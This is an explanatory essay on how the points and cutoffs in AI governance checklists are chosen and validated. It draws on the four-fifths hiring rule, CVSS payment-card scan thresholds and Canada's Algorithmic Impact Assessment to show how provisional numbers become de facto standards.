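# Testing the weights and cutoffs of AI governance checklists before they become standards

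## What a scored checklist is and what it means to validate one

A scored checklist is a list of questions whose answers earn points that the user combines into one score. Doctors use such lists to decide who needs a scan, and lenders use them to decide who gets a loan. Organisations that build or buy AI systems now use them to decide how closely to examine a system before releasing it.

Suppose a company rates every planned AI deployment on three questions.

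| Item | Points for "yes" |
|---|---|
| Does the system act without a person's approval? | 3 |
| Does it handle sensitive data? | 2 |
| Does it face the public? | 1 |

A deployment that scores 3 or more goes to a review board. Each question is an item, and the points it adds to the score are its weight. The score of 3 is a cutoff, a score at which the required action changes. If the company adds a second cutoff, requiring a director to sign off at 5 or more, the two cutoffs divide the scores into three ranges, called bands: Low (0 to 2), Medium (3 to 4) and High (5 to 6).

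The company made a judgment about risk when it chose these numbers. Acting without approval counts as much as sensitive data and public exposure combined, so an agent that tidies an internal calendar on its own gets the same 3 points as a public chatbot that handles medical records. If the company had given each item one point and kept the cutoff at 3, only a deployment with three yeses would reach the board.

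### Why people choose the numbers by judgement

Nobody derived the 3, 2 and 1 from data, and real AI checklists often start the same way. *The next question after Turing's question* (2025) introduces an AI test named GROW-AI, in which a system needs a score of 2.4 to pass and is eliminated if it scores below 2.0 in any one arena. The researchers call their weights provisional and plan to recalibrate them on data. A provisional number is a weight or cutoff proposed as a starting value, to be revised when evidence arrives.

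Giving every dimension equal weight is also a judgement. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) uses a panel's scores for vendors, from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions, and adds the nine averages without weighting them, for a total between 9 and 90. The paper defends equal weights for teaching people about the market, but advises anyone choosing a platform to work out weights for their own workload.

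This guesswork is necessary because the outcome, the later event that a score should predict, has usually not happened yet when someone has to decide. For the three-item checklist, the outcome might be a serious incident within a year of release. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites rules of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group for testing a clinical model on new patients. If 2 per cent of deployments have a serious incident each year, observing 100 incidents would take 5,000 deployments followed for a year. A company with 40 deployments would wait 125 years, but it has to decide now which of them the board should see.

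Under the scheme in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), assessors assign likelihood scores from available evidence, expert judgement and professional experience, without a statistical likelihood function. This is a reasonable way to begin, and arguably better than having a reviewer apply private weights that nobody can inspect. But once a number is written down, later estimates shift towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

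### Four claims that need separate evidence

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) follows the measurement theorist Messick in treating validity as a property of the interpretations people draw from scores in a particular context, not of the checklist itself. Suppose a deployment scores 5. The board might conclude that another reviewer would also have given it a 5, that it is riskier than a deployment with a 2, that about one in ten deployments with that score will have a serious incident, or that sending it to review will prevent harm. Any of these conclusions can be false while the others are true.

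**Reliability** is how consistently different raters give the same case the same score. Suppose two reviewers rate the same 20 deployments and each sends 16 to the board. If they both send 14 of the same cases and both hold back 2, they agree on 16 cases, or 80 per cent. Two people who each picked 16 of the 20 at random would agree about 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement by dividing the gain over chance by the largest possible gain, which gives (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

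The Wells score, which doctors use to estimate the chance of a blood clot in the lungs, does little better, with kappas of 0.38 and 0.47 in studies that Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues cite. One of its items, whether another diagnosis is less likely, is a matter of opinion and had a kappa of 0.50 on its own. Reviewers could just as easily disagree about "Does the system act without a person's approval?" if an agent sends emails that a manager has thirty seconds to recall.

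A high correlation between raters does not show that the scoring is reliable. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) points out that the correlation is a perfect 1.0 even when one rater scores every case exactly one level higher than another. In the three-item checklist, a reviewer who counts employees as "the public" adds one point to every internal tool. A tool that handles payroll data then scores 3 with that reviewer and 2 with a colleague, so only the first reviewer sends it to the board.

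There is little evidence on how well people agree when they rate AI systems, and some of it shows poor agreement. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists judged the safety of language models in mental health conversations. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was between 0.087 and 0.295. The researchers read this as a sign that nobody had defined "safe" tightly enough to measure. Nobody can calculate agreement for the vendor ratings in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, because the team did not keep each rater's scores. Even good agreement would not show that a rating measures what it is meant to, since reviewers can agree perfectly on something irrelevant.

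**Discrimination** is how well a score ranks cases that have the outcome above cases that do not. The usual measure is the c statistic, also known as the AUROC. Suppose five deployments were scored and then ran for a year. The two that had incidents had scored 5 and 3, and the three that had none had scored 4, 2 and 0. Pairing each incident with each non-incident gives six pairs. The deployment with the incident had the higher score in five of them, all except the pair with scores of 3 and 4, so the c statistic is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

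The c statistic depends only on how a model ranks cases. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the c statistic unchanged, but a woman at extremely high risk would then get advice against the surgery she needs.

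**Calibration** is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. Suppose the company's policy states that one High deployment in ten will have a serious incident within a year. The company follows 50 of them, expects 5 to have incidents, and counts 15. High deployments may still have incidents far more often than Low ones, but the observed rate is three times the stated one. If the policy had given no figure for "High", the company could not have tested its calibration, because there would be no predicted frequency to compare with the results.

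A model can keep ranking cases well while its calibration worsens, as happened with the heart surgery model EuroSCORE. Researchers compared its predictions of death in hospital with the outcomes of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, the model predicted 5.6 per cent mortality on average, against 4.1 per cent observed. By the end, it predicted 7.6 per cent against 2.8. Its c statistic, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout. Surgeons who used the model only for ranking had little reason to notice that, by the end, it would have led them to quote patients a risk of death nearly three times too high on average.

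**External validation** means testing an unchanged score on cases from a place or time that its makers did not use to build it. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, explain that the tester applies the model as its developers specified it, without refitting it to the new data. Imagine that the three-item checklist reaches a c statistic of 0.80 at a bank, and a hospital group then applies the same points to its own deployments and gets 0.65. One likely cause is that nearly every hospital system handles sensitive data, so that item gives almost all of them the same 2 points and does little to distinguish them. Facing the public adds 1 point, which brings the total to 3, so almost every public-facing system goes to the board.

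Drops of this size are ordinary in medicine. When researchers tested 104 models for cardiovascular disease on outside data, the median c statistic fell from 0.76 to 0.64. About a third of the fall came from the new patients being more alike, which makes them harder to rank by risk. Given results like these, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* that calling a model "validated" merely because it has been through a validation study is unhelpful and arguably misleading. An auditor who sees the word in a checklist's documentation should ask which claim the study tested, on whose cases, and when.

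**An impact study** tests whether using a score improves decisions or results, and it needs a comparison group. Suppose 20 product teams adopt the three-item checklist while 20 others carry on as before. After a year, the first group has sent twice as many deployments to review as the second, but each group has had six serious incidents. The checklist changed what teams did, but these numbers give no evidence that it prevented serious incidents.

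*Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that randomised 79 anaesthesia physicians, who treated over 12,000 surgical patients, either to see each patient's predicted risk of nausea after surgery or to work as usual. Physicians who saw the predictions gave more preventive drugs, but their patients had nausea just as often. When the team added a treatment recommendation to the predictions in a second study, patients did better. That study compared periods before and after the change, and 34 of its 42 physicians had already taken part in the trial, so the recommendation may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the two studies suggest that the effect of a score depends heavily on what follows from it, which for an AI checklist means what the review board does. Such studies are rare. *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3*,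 a 2013 paper on prognostic models, reported finding two in a systematic literature search.

### What evidence cannot decide about a cutoff

Return to the company, and grant it the data it lacks: 100 deployments followed for a year, 10 of them with serious incidents.

| Cutoff | Sent to review | Incidents caught | Incidents missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 8 | 2 | 32 |
| 5 | 12 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

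Two honest analysts with the same records will fill in this table the same way, but they may disagree about which row to choose because that choice is a value judgment. The lower cutoff catches three more incidents but adds 25 needless reviews. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an incident causes, how burdensome a review is, and who bears the harm and the burden.

*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example of the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. In the ADNEX data it analyses, a cutoff at 10 per cent risk misses 3 of every 100 cancers and flags 30 of every 100 benign tumours. A cutoff at 50 per cent misses 24 and flags 10. Clinicians consulted from different countries considered cutoffs from 5 to 40 per cent defensible. Using a 5 per cent cutoff means accepting up to 19 unnecessary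 advanced operations for each cancer treated, compared with up to three for every two cancers at 40 per cent.

Choosing a cutoff with software still involves a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. A program can find the cutoff that produces the fewest errors, which for ADNEX was 31 per cent, but this treats a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad, and hardly any doctor or patient would. It is better to state openly how bad each error is relative to the other, as net benefit does by multiplying false alarms by a stated weight before subtracting them from true ones.

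### Standards, laws and numbers that people follow anyway

How much scrutiny a weight or cutoff needs depends partly on who has to follow it. The two organisations that matter most here are NIST and ISO. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a measurement laboratory within the Department of Commerce and does not regulate. According to Standards Portal's *U.S. Standards System*, it guides other federal agencies on voluntary standards but has no control over them. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is an independent, non-governmental body whose members are national standards organisations. Those members nominate experts, who draft standards in technical committees and put them to a vote.

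ISO and its sister body for electrical technology, the IEC, issued ISO/IEC 42001, the first management system standard for AI, and NIST issued the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Neither document supplies the numbers for a checklist like the one above. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) observes that these documents are high-level by design and leave open practical matters such as where an organisation should check an approval threshold.

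A consensus standard is a document that a standards body approves under published voting rules. Under Circular A-119, the US federal policy issued by the White House budget office (OMB), the process should be open and balanced, with due process and a way to appeal. The circular defines consensus as general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity. ISO's *Consumers and Standards* adds that no important interest should remain in "sustained opposition" on a substantial issue, and that members review every international standard at least once every five years.

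Even then, nobody has to comply until a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. A law can make a standard binding on everyone in its jurisdiction by citing it. The EU's AI Act works less directly. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) explains that a company that follows the harmonised European standards is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements.

A de facto standard is a practice that people must in effect follow, even though no standards body or law has adopted it. If large customers began to demand the three-item checklist from every AI supplier, a supplier whose product scored 3 would have to go through review or lose the sale, and the cutoff would bind that supplier as firmly as many regulations do.

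## How a provisional number becomes a de facto standard

A cutoff of 3 can bind a supplier who never met the people who chose it only if other organisations adopt it one after another. Each of them can have a sensible reason for doing so.

Suppose the company from the previous section posts its checklist online with a note that the points are a starting guess. A trade association that needs a cutoff for its members' guidance reprints the checklist without the note. A software firm builds the association's checklist into a compliance tool that opens a review ticket for any total of 3 or more. Auditors who use the tool start to report an unreviewed total of 3 as a failing, and a large buyer requires its suppliers to have no such failings. Finally, a regulator looking for established practice cites the association, though nobody has checked whether 3 is the right number.

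| Step | Sign that it is happening | What going back costs |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Outsiders quote the number and ask how it applies to them | A corrected page and a notice to readers |
| Copying into other frameworks | The number appears without its caveats, or with a citation to another copy | Finding every copy and persuading each owner to change it |
| Coding into software | The number is a default setting, and users see only "pass" or "review" | A new release, and old results that no longer compare with new ones |
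| Use in audits and contracts | People ask whether a system passed, not what it scored | Renegotiated contracts, repeated audits, and past passes that become failures |
| Citation by a regulator | A rule, guideline or enforcement notice repeats the number | Formal rulemaking, lawsuits, and years in which old and new rules coexist |

A number can skip some of these steps or go through them in a different order. Practices without numbers become standard in a similar way, as Gupta (2024) describes in *Industry AI "Standards" May Be a Good Band-Aid*. Social media companies set up complaint systems voluntarily, and India and the European Union later required them. Model cards, which describe how a model was trained and what safety measures its developers took, also began as a voluntary practice and now appear in a recital of the EU's AI Act. But companies can adapt a complaint system or a model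 card to their own products, while a cutoff is usually reused unchanged, even if it was chosen for very different cases.

### The four-fifths rule

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in employment. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the ban also covers requirements that look neutral but exclude one group more than another, unless they relate to the job. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact. Enforcement staff then needed to know how large a gap in pass rates should worry them.

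In 1971, California's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled a panel of 32 professionals, the Technical Advisory Committee on Testing, and the state's 1972 guidelines set the threshold at 80 per cent. Dan Biddle's handbook *Adverse Impact and Test Validation* relays a participant's account of two compromises behind that figure. The drafters wanted a statistical test but thought it impractical for the commission's field staff. Some favoured 70 per cent and others 90, so they settled on 80.

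Three federal agencies put the four-fifths figure into their own guidelines in 1976. Two years later, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, joined them in adopting the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not if it rests on small numbers. In 1979 the agencies added that the figure was a rule of thumb and not a legal definition.

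The caveats matter because the ratio ignores how many people took the test.

| | Group A passes | Group B passes | Ratio | Under the rule | Chance of a gap this large if passes fell at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 12 of 20 (60%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 0.75 | Flagged | About 53% |
| Large employer | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 0.83 | Not flagged | Less than one in a billion |

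At the small employer, one more pass in group B would lift the ratio to 0.83, which meets the 0.8 cutoff. With 20 applicants in each group and exactly a 50 per cent chance of passing for everyone, luck alone would push the ratio below 0.8 about 46 per cent of the time. At the large employer, luck cannot plausibly explain the gap. Group B would have had 200 more passes at group A's rate, but the rule does not flag the gap. Neither result settles whether the test is fair, since that also depends on whether it measures something the job requires.

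In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), four justices of the US Supreme Court noted that critics had attacked the four-fifths rule on technical grounds and that it was only a rule of thumb for the courts. Computer scientists were less careful. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2015), turned the 80 per cent figure into a mathematical definition of disparate impact that an algorithm could satisfy. IBM's open-source toolkit AI Fairness 360 calculates the same ratio, and its demonstration marks values between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair. Watkins, McKenna and Chen object to this use of the ratio in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022). A program that computes only the ratio leaves out the rest of the legal case. In law, a low ratio is at most the start, because the employer can still show that the test relates to the job, and the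 plaintiff can still propose a less harmful alternative.

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) examined the public claims of 18 companies selling algorithmic hiring assessments and found that several used the four-fifths rule to measure fairness. A developer can meet that target by removing inputs until the ratio of selection rates between groups rises above 0.8. This may well reduce a real disparity. It also makes 0.8 the point at which the developer stops looking for ways to reduce the disparity further, though passing the cutoff doesn't in itself make a ratio of 0.81 acceptable.

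New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, brought the ratio into AI audits. An employer that screens candidates with an automated tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias no more than a year before using it, and must publish a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and race category by dividing the category's selection rate by the highest one. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scored above the median.

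The city's rules set no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. But a reader who knows the federal rule will see 0.75 as a failure and 0.83 as a pass, so the federal cutoff can still influence the response to an audit. The size of this effect is hard to measure because few employers have published audits. Wright, Muenster and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) found audit reports from only 18 of the 391 employers it checked. The law gives employers discretion over whether their tools fall within its scope, so a missing report does not prove a violation.

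### Withdrawing the four-fifths rule

In 2026 the federal government began to dismantle the Guidelines, which makes the rule an unusually clear test of what it takes to reverse a standard. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued to the EEOC on 9 June, concludes that the Guidelines are unlawful because employers can be liable for unequal results without regard to their likely intent, which pushes them to make decisions based on race. The opinion gives the example of New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates outperformed others.

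The lawyers also objected to the proof that the Guidelines demand from an employer whose test has an adverse impact. They counted 34 essential documentation requirements for a study showing that a test predicts job performance, whereas they read Title VII as requiring an employer to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. These objections concern the legal framework around the number and don't help an employer tell whether a gap in pass rates is real or due to chance.

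Agencies acted separately, and not all of them because of the opinion:

- The Office of Personnel Management, OPM, which oversees federal hiring, removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations to bring them into line with the opinion. Its interim rule took effect on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. Federal employers must still use selection procedures that relate to the job.
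- The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) deleted the copy that applied to federal contractors, with effect from 26 October. The department stated that this did not affect other agencies' use of the Guidelines. It had proposed the change in July 2025, almost a year before the opinion, after President Trump revoked the executive order that those regulations implemented.
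- The EEOC planned to rescind its own copy in November, with effect from January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The rescission had gone to the White House for review by October, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported, and no news of a final rule had followed by early December.

Even a final rule from the EEOC would leave disparate-impact claims in place, because Congress wrote them into Title VII in 1991. The Justice Department told businesses in an opinion that aptitude tests and background checks do not violate Title VII simply because groups' results differ. But lawyers and economists interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) said the opinion does not bind courts and cannot protect employers from private lawsuits or state enforcement,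 so they advised employers to keep measuring disparities.

If the Guidelines are withdrawn, employers would also lose an accepted method for defending a test. The National Law Review describes the rescission as ending this safe harbour but not the liability. It leaves open whether judges will still find the old validation principles persuasive, and warns employers against discarding records they may need in court. Whether to drop the four-fifths rule from a hiring tool is therefore a legal decision for each employer, even after the agencies drop it. New York City's impact ratio depends on city law, so the federal changes don't affect it.

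### CVSS and the score of 4.0

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software security flaws from 0 to 10. An analyst answers questions such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and how much confidential data the attacker could see. A formula turns the answers into a score. The US National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the president, sponsored the first version, released in 2005. The council then handed CVSS to FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, where a special interest group now maintains it.

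According to FIRST's specification for version 3.1, the group's members assigned answers and severity bands (Low, Medium, High and Critical) to real flaws and decided which range of scores each band should cover. They then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its scores fell into the proposed bands. The weights therefore come from the members' judgement of severity, not from records of attacks or losses.

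Payment-card companies gave one of these scores a direct commercial effect. The PCI Security Standards Council, founded in 2006 by five card brands, sets security rules that merchants must follow under their contracts with banks and card networks. Merchants covered by its scanning requirement need a passing scan of their internet-facing systems from an approved vendor at least once every three months. In general, any flaw with a CVSS base score of 4.0 or more, the bottom of the Medium band, fails the scan.

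Suppose an attacker can exploit a flaw over the internet without a password or any action by a user, and the flaw exposes a limited amount of data. CVSS version 3.1 adds two numbers, one for how easy the flaw is to exploit and one for the damage, and rounds up the total. If the attack is simple, the numbers are 3.89 and 1.41, and the score is 5.3. If the attack is complex, the first number drops to 2.22 and the score is 3.7. That one answer decides whether a merchant passes the scan, and CVSS raters often disagree. The result also depends on the weight of 0.22 that the formula gives to a limited loss of confidentiality. If FIRST had chosen 0.30, the complex attack would score 4.2 and the merchant would fail in that case too.

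The council also considers the type of flaw. A flaw that only lets an attacker knock a site offline does not cause a failure, whatever its score, while one that lets an attacker inject database commands causes an automatic failure. The 4.0 cutoff applies to every flaw not covered by an exception, and a merchant cannot avoid it by showing that a particular flaw scored 4.3 is harmless in general. The merchant has to fix the flaw or take a dispute to the scanning vendor.

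In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), Spring, Hatleback and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute argued that organisations use CVSS to measure risk when its designers meant it to measure technical severity, and that FIRST had not justified the formula by theory or evidence. They also objected that the formula assigns numbers to answers that have only an order. "High" is worse than "Low", but nobody has shown by how much. The version 3.1 formula values a high loss of confidentiality at 0.56 and a low one at 0.22, so the high loss counts about two and a half times as much. Without a reason for that ratio, the difference between a 3.9 and a 4.0 has no clear meaning, yet the result of a payment-card scan depends on it.

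FIRST's group responded in the documents for its next versions. The user guide for version 3.1, released in June 2019, six months after the paper, stressed that CVSS measures severity and should not be used on its own to assess risk. This dealt with the misuse but left the formula largely unchanged.

For version 4.0, released in November 2023, the group sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 sets, asked experts to compare examples from them, and used the comparisons to rank the sets from least to most severe. These comparisons are a better basis for a ranking than a formula with unexplained weights, but they are still expert opinion, and ranking sets by severity cannot show whether fixing everything above a certain score prevents break-ins. FIRST never promised that the ranking would show this. The payment-card council attached a consequence to the score, so it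 has more to justify about 4.0 than FIRST does.

FIRST replaced the formula but kept the cutoffs. It asked experts to place the boundaries between severity bands to match version 3, and Medium still starts at 4.0. Moving the cutoffs would have disrupted the policies and products that used the bands. For example, a 2019 directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. In 2021, CISA also ordered agencies to fix flaws that attackers were known to be using, whatever their score, without replacing the 2019 directive. OWASP, a software security non-profit, now builds its draft score for AI agents on a CVSS score.

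### When companies fill the gap

Sometimes a number spreads because a law calls for a judgement and no official body has supplied the details. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate but leaves much of the detail to standards that are late. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that the companies providing AI systems then write the missing rules. A provider has to certify that its system is accurate enough, so it decides how accurate is enough and records the decision in its documentation. When someone is harmed, courts and regulators look for a benchmark, and the provider's may be the only one available.

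The article's example is a government agency that uses AI to screen benefit claims for fraud, with no official limit on false accusations. Suppose the vendor's documentation lists 5 per cent as an acceptable false-alarm rate. If the agency screens 200,000 honest claimants, it will wrongly flag 10,000 of them while the system performs as documented. The Dutch tax administration wrongly accused about 26,000 families after using a risk-scoring algorithm on childcare benefit claims, and Just Security attributes part of the harm to the lack of an external limit that would have forced an earlier correction. A published limit could have prompted questions sooner, but only if someone outside the agency had been counting the wrongful accusations.

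In American hiring law, Title VII does not define a disparity or a fair test. Agencies supplied those details in the 1978 Guidelines, which they wrote for paper-and-pencil tests. Just Security calls the Guidelines the kind of joint work between lawyers and technical experts that AI regulation needs, and argues that companies selling AI hiring tools now fill the gaps with internal documents. Experts and officials did work together on the Guidelines' four-fifths rule, but the number they chose was a compromise that works badly for both small and large groups.

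Model evaluations can also become de facto standards. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, start from a definition of standards as technical, agreed on by experts and usually approved by a recognised body. They argue that companies and governments now use the language of standards for AI evaluations that have not gone through this process, and that the companies selling AI also design and promote many of the tests. This language gives evaluation results an authority that nobody has established. GPT-4's passing score on the bar exam made headlines, although passing the exam is not the same as practising law. A buyer who requires an AI legal assistant to match that pass is using a cutoff that examiners designed for human graduates.

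It is uncertain how far this has gone. Just Security's claim about courts is a prediction, and it cites no judgment that adopted a provider's threshold. It also acknowledges that a judge or regulator may reject a provider's document, which gives careful providers a reason to choose defensible numbers. Older law also limits what providers can define for themselves. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes that the test for any screening tool under civil rights law is whether it measures what the job requires. A vendor cannot settle that question by declaring its own tool accurate in its documentation.

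Companies also don't always agree closely enough to create a standard. Gupta points out that Meta disclosed the training data for its first LLaMA model but not for Llama 2, and that the contents of model cards vary by company. If ten vendors each document a different acceptable error rate, a court has no customary number to rely on. The risk is larger when vendors start copying one another, or when one large customer demands the same figure from all of them, as mortgage lenders did with a credit score of 620.

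Legislators and critics can also refuse to leave the details for later. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act left key terms and obligations to future regulations. Industry, unions, academics and civil society groups objected that nobody could judge rules that did not yet exist, and the bill died in 2025. For enacted rules as well, Just Security proposes testing whether a regulator can use the rule to judge a provider against something other than the provider's own choices. For a scored checklist, that means someone other than the vendor must be able to find out who chose the cutoff, for which cases, and on what evidence.

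## Tracing where each number came from

A reviewer can find out who chose a cutoff, and on what evidence, by listing every figure in the checklist that can change a result and noting who set it, what they based it on and what reason they gave. The list should include the cutoffs and all the weights, even equal ones. It should also include items that are easier to miss, which are the multiplier at the end of a formula, the half point for a partial answer, the points for a question nobody could answer, and the rounding rule.

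Each entry then gets one of four labels.

| Label | What it means | Example | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | Someone estimated the number from recorded outcomes | A weight in a clinical model fitted to patients' records | The dataset, its dates and how many outcomes it holds |
| Elicited from experts | Experts answered a set question under a recorded procedure | The severity ranking behind CVSS 4.0 | The question, the panel and each expert's answer |
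| Borrowed | The drafters copied it from another source | The payment-card cutoff of 4.0, the bottom of the CVSS Medium band | The original source, and its label |
| Chosen by the drafters | The drafters settled it among themselves | The 80 per cent in California's 1972 hiring guidelines | Their reason, if they recorded one |

A borrowed number needs a second label for its origin. The 0.8 in IBM's AI Fairness 360 traces back through the federal hiring Guidelines to California's committee, so its full entry is "borrowed, originally chosen by the drafters".

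The label "elicited" should apply to a number only if identifiable experts each gave a judgement on it and someone kept their answers. Drafters who circulate a draft and invite comments have consulted people, but they still choose the numbers themselves. Until somebody produces a record of the experts' answers, a number counts as chosen by the drafters.

The labels don't show whether a number is good, because measured weights can fail on new cases and drafters' guesses can turn out well. Reviewers can decide which numbers to test first by working a few real cases through the checklist and seeing which entries change the required action. Weights that never move a case across a cutoff can be tested later.

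### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment when they automate an administrative decision, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The scoring rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026). A department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 questions about mitigation, worth up to 77. If it earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, it may take 15 per cent off its risk score. The risk score, as a percentage of 169, then determines the project's impact level, from Level I (little to no impact) to Level IV (very high impact). Higher levels have stricter requirements, including for peer review and human involvement in decisions.

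| Number | Value | Label | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for each answer | For example, 4 for using personal information | Chosen by the drafters, after consultation | How much the question matters relative to the others |
| Points for an unknown answer | The lowest available | Chosen by the drafters | None |
| Mitigation needed for the deduction | 80% | Chosen by the drafters | None |
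| Size of the deduction | 15% | Chosen by the drafters | None |
| Cutoffs between levels | 25%, 50%, 75% | Chosen by the drafters | None |

Kaye explains the points in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, a 2024 World Privacy Forum article that draws on interviews with two of the officials who oversee the tool. Treasury Board staff decided how significant each question was relative to the others, and adjusted the scoring as they added questions. They could hardly have based the points on data from past assessments, since departments had published only 22 when the article appeared.

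Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how points were assigned to a model that sorts a backlog of unemployment benefit recalculations. The model predicts whether a recalculation will raise a claimant's benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the department can close the "no change" cases. The worst error is to close the case of someone who is owed more money. The department rated the effect on claimants' economic interests as "little to no impact", which earned 1 point.

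The project scored 30 points and was rated Level I, which requires no peer review and allows decisions without direct human involvement. Questions about data accounted for 18 of the 30 points. Using personal information, drawing on several data sources and connecting to other IT systems added 4 points each. The five questions about effects on rights, equality, health, economic interests and the environment added 5 points in total. The respondent also received a mitigation point for running a closed system with no connections to any other, even though they had already answered that the system would interface with other IT systems.

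The same balance holds in the 2026 edition, where the data section is worth up to 55 points and the impact section up to 52. Suppose a project scored the maximum for impact, type of decision (8) and algorithm (15), and nothing elsewhere. Its total would be 75 of 169, or 44 per cent, which is Level II, "moderate impact". This exact case is unlikely, because a real project would also score points for data. But even a project with the worst possible answers about harm to people needs points from other sections to reach Level III.

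#### Unknown answers

A team that does not know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the team gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but incautious for risk questions, where not knowing counts as low risk.

Suppose a project's true answers would give it 88 risk points, or 52 per cent, which is Level III. The team fills in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, as the Treasury Board requires, and does not yet know whether the system will use several data sources. If that question is worth 4 points, as it was in the benefits assessment, and the team chooses the lowest option, worth 0, the project scores 84 points, or 49.7 per cent, and starts at Level II.

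Departments must complete the assessment again before the system goes into production, which should catch such cases if the team has learned the answer by then. Counting every unknown at the highest score instead could impose requirements on early projects that they will never need, and tempt teams to guess. A team can avoid both problems by scoring the project twice, once with unknowns at the lowest option and once at the highest. At that stage, the missing answers matter only if the two totals fall in different bands, in which case the team knows to find them out first.

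#### The deduction

A department gets the 15 per cent deduction only if it scores at least 80 per cent of the 77 mitigation points. That threshold is 61.6, so a department with 61 points gets no deduction and one with 62 gets the full 15 per cent.

| | 61 mitigation points | 62 mitigation points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the maximum | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| Raw risk score | 88 | 88 |
| Score after any deduction | 88 | 74.8 |
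| Share of 169 | 52.1% | 44.3% |
| Level | III | II |

In the benefits assessment, keeping a log of the times staff overrode the system earned only one point. Such a log is useful, but nobody has shown that it makes the difference between a high-impact system and a moderate one. The deduction for mitigation also matters most where the stakes are highest. With 62 mitigation points, any project with a raw score from 129 to 149 drops from Level IV to Level III. Those 21 scores are more than half of the 41 whole-number scores in Level IV.

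The published rules leave two details to the software, one of which is how to apply the deduction. "15% is deducted from the raw impact score" most naturally means multiplying the score by 0.85, but a programmer could also read it as subtracting 15 percentage points from the final percentage. A raw score of 88 is Level II under both readings, but a raw score of 105 becomes 52.8 per cent under the first and 47.1 per cent under the second, which fall in different levels.

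The published bands also leave gaps, because they run from 0 to 25 per cent, 26 to 50, 51 to 75 and 76 to 100. A project with 85 points has 50.3 per cent, which falls between Level II and Level III. It is Level II if the percentage is rounded to the nearest whole number, but Level III if anything over 50 counts as the next band.

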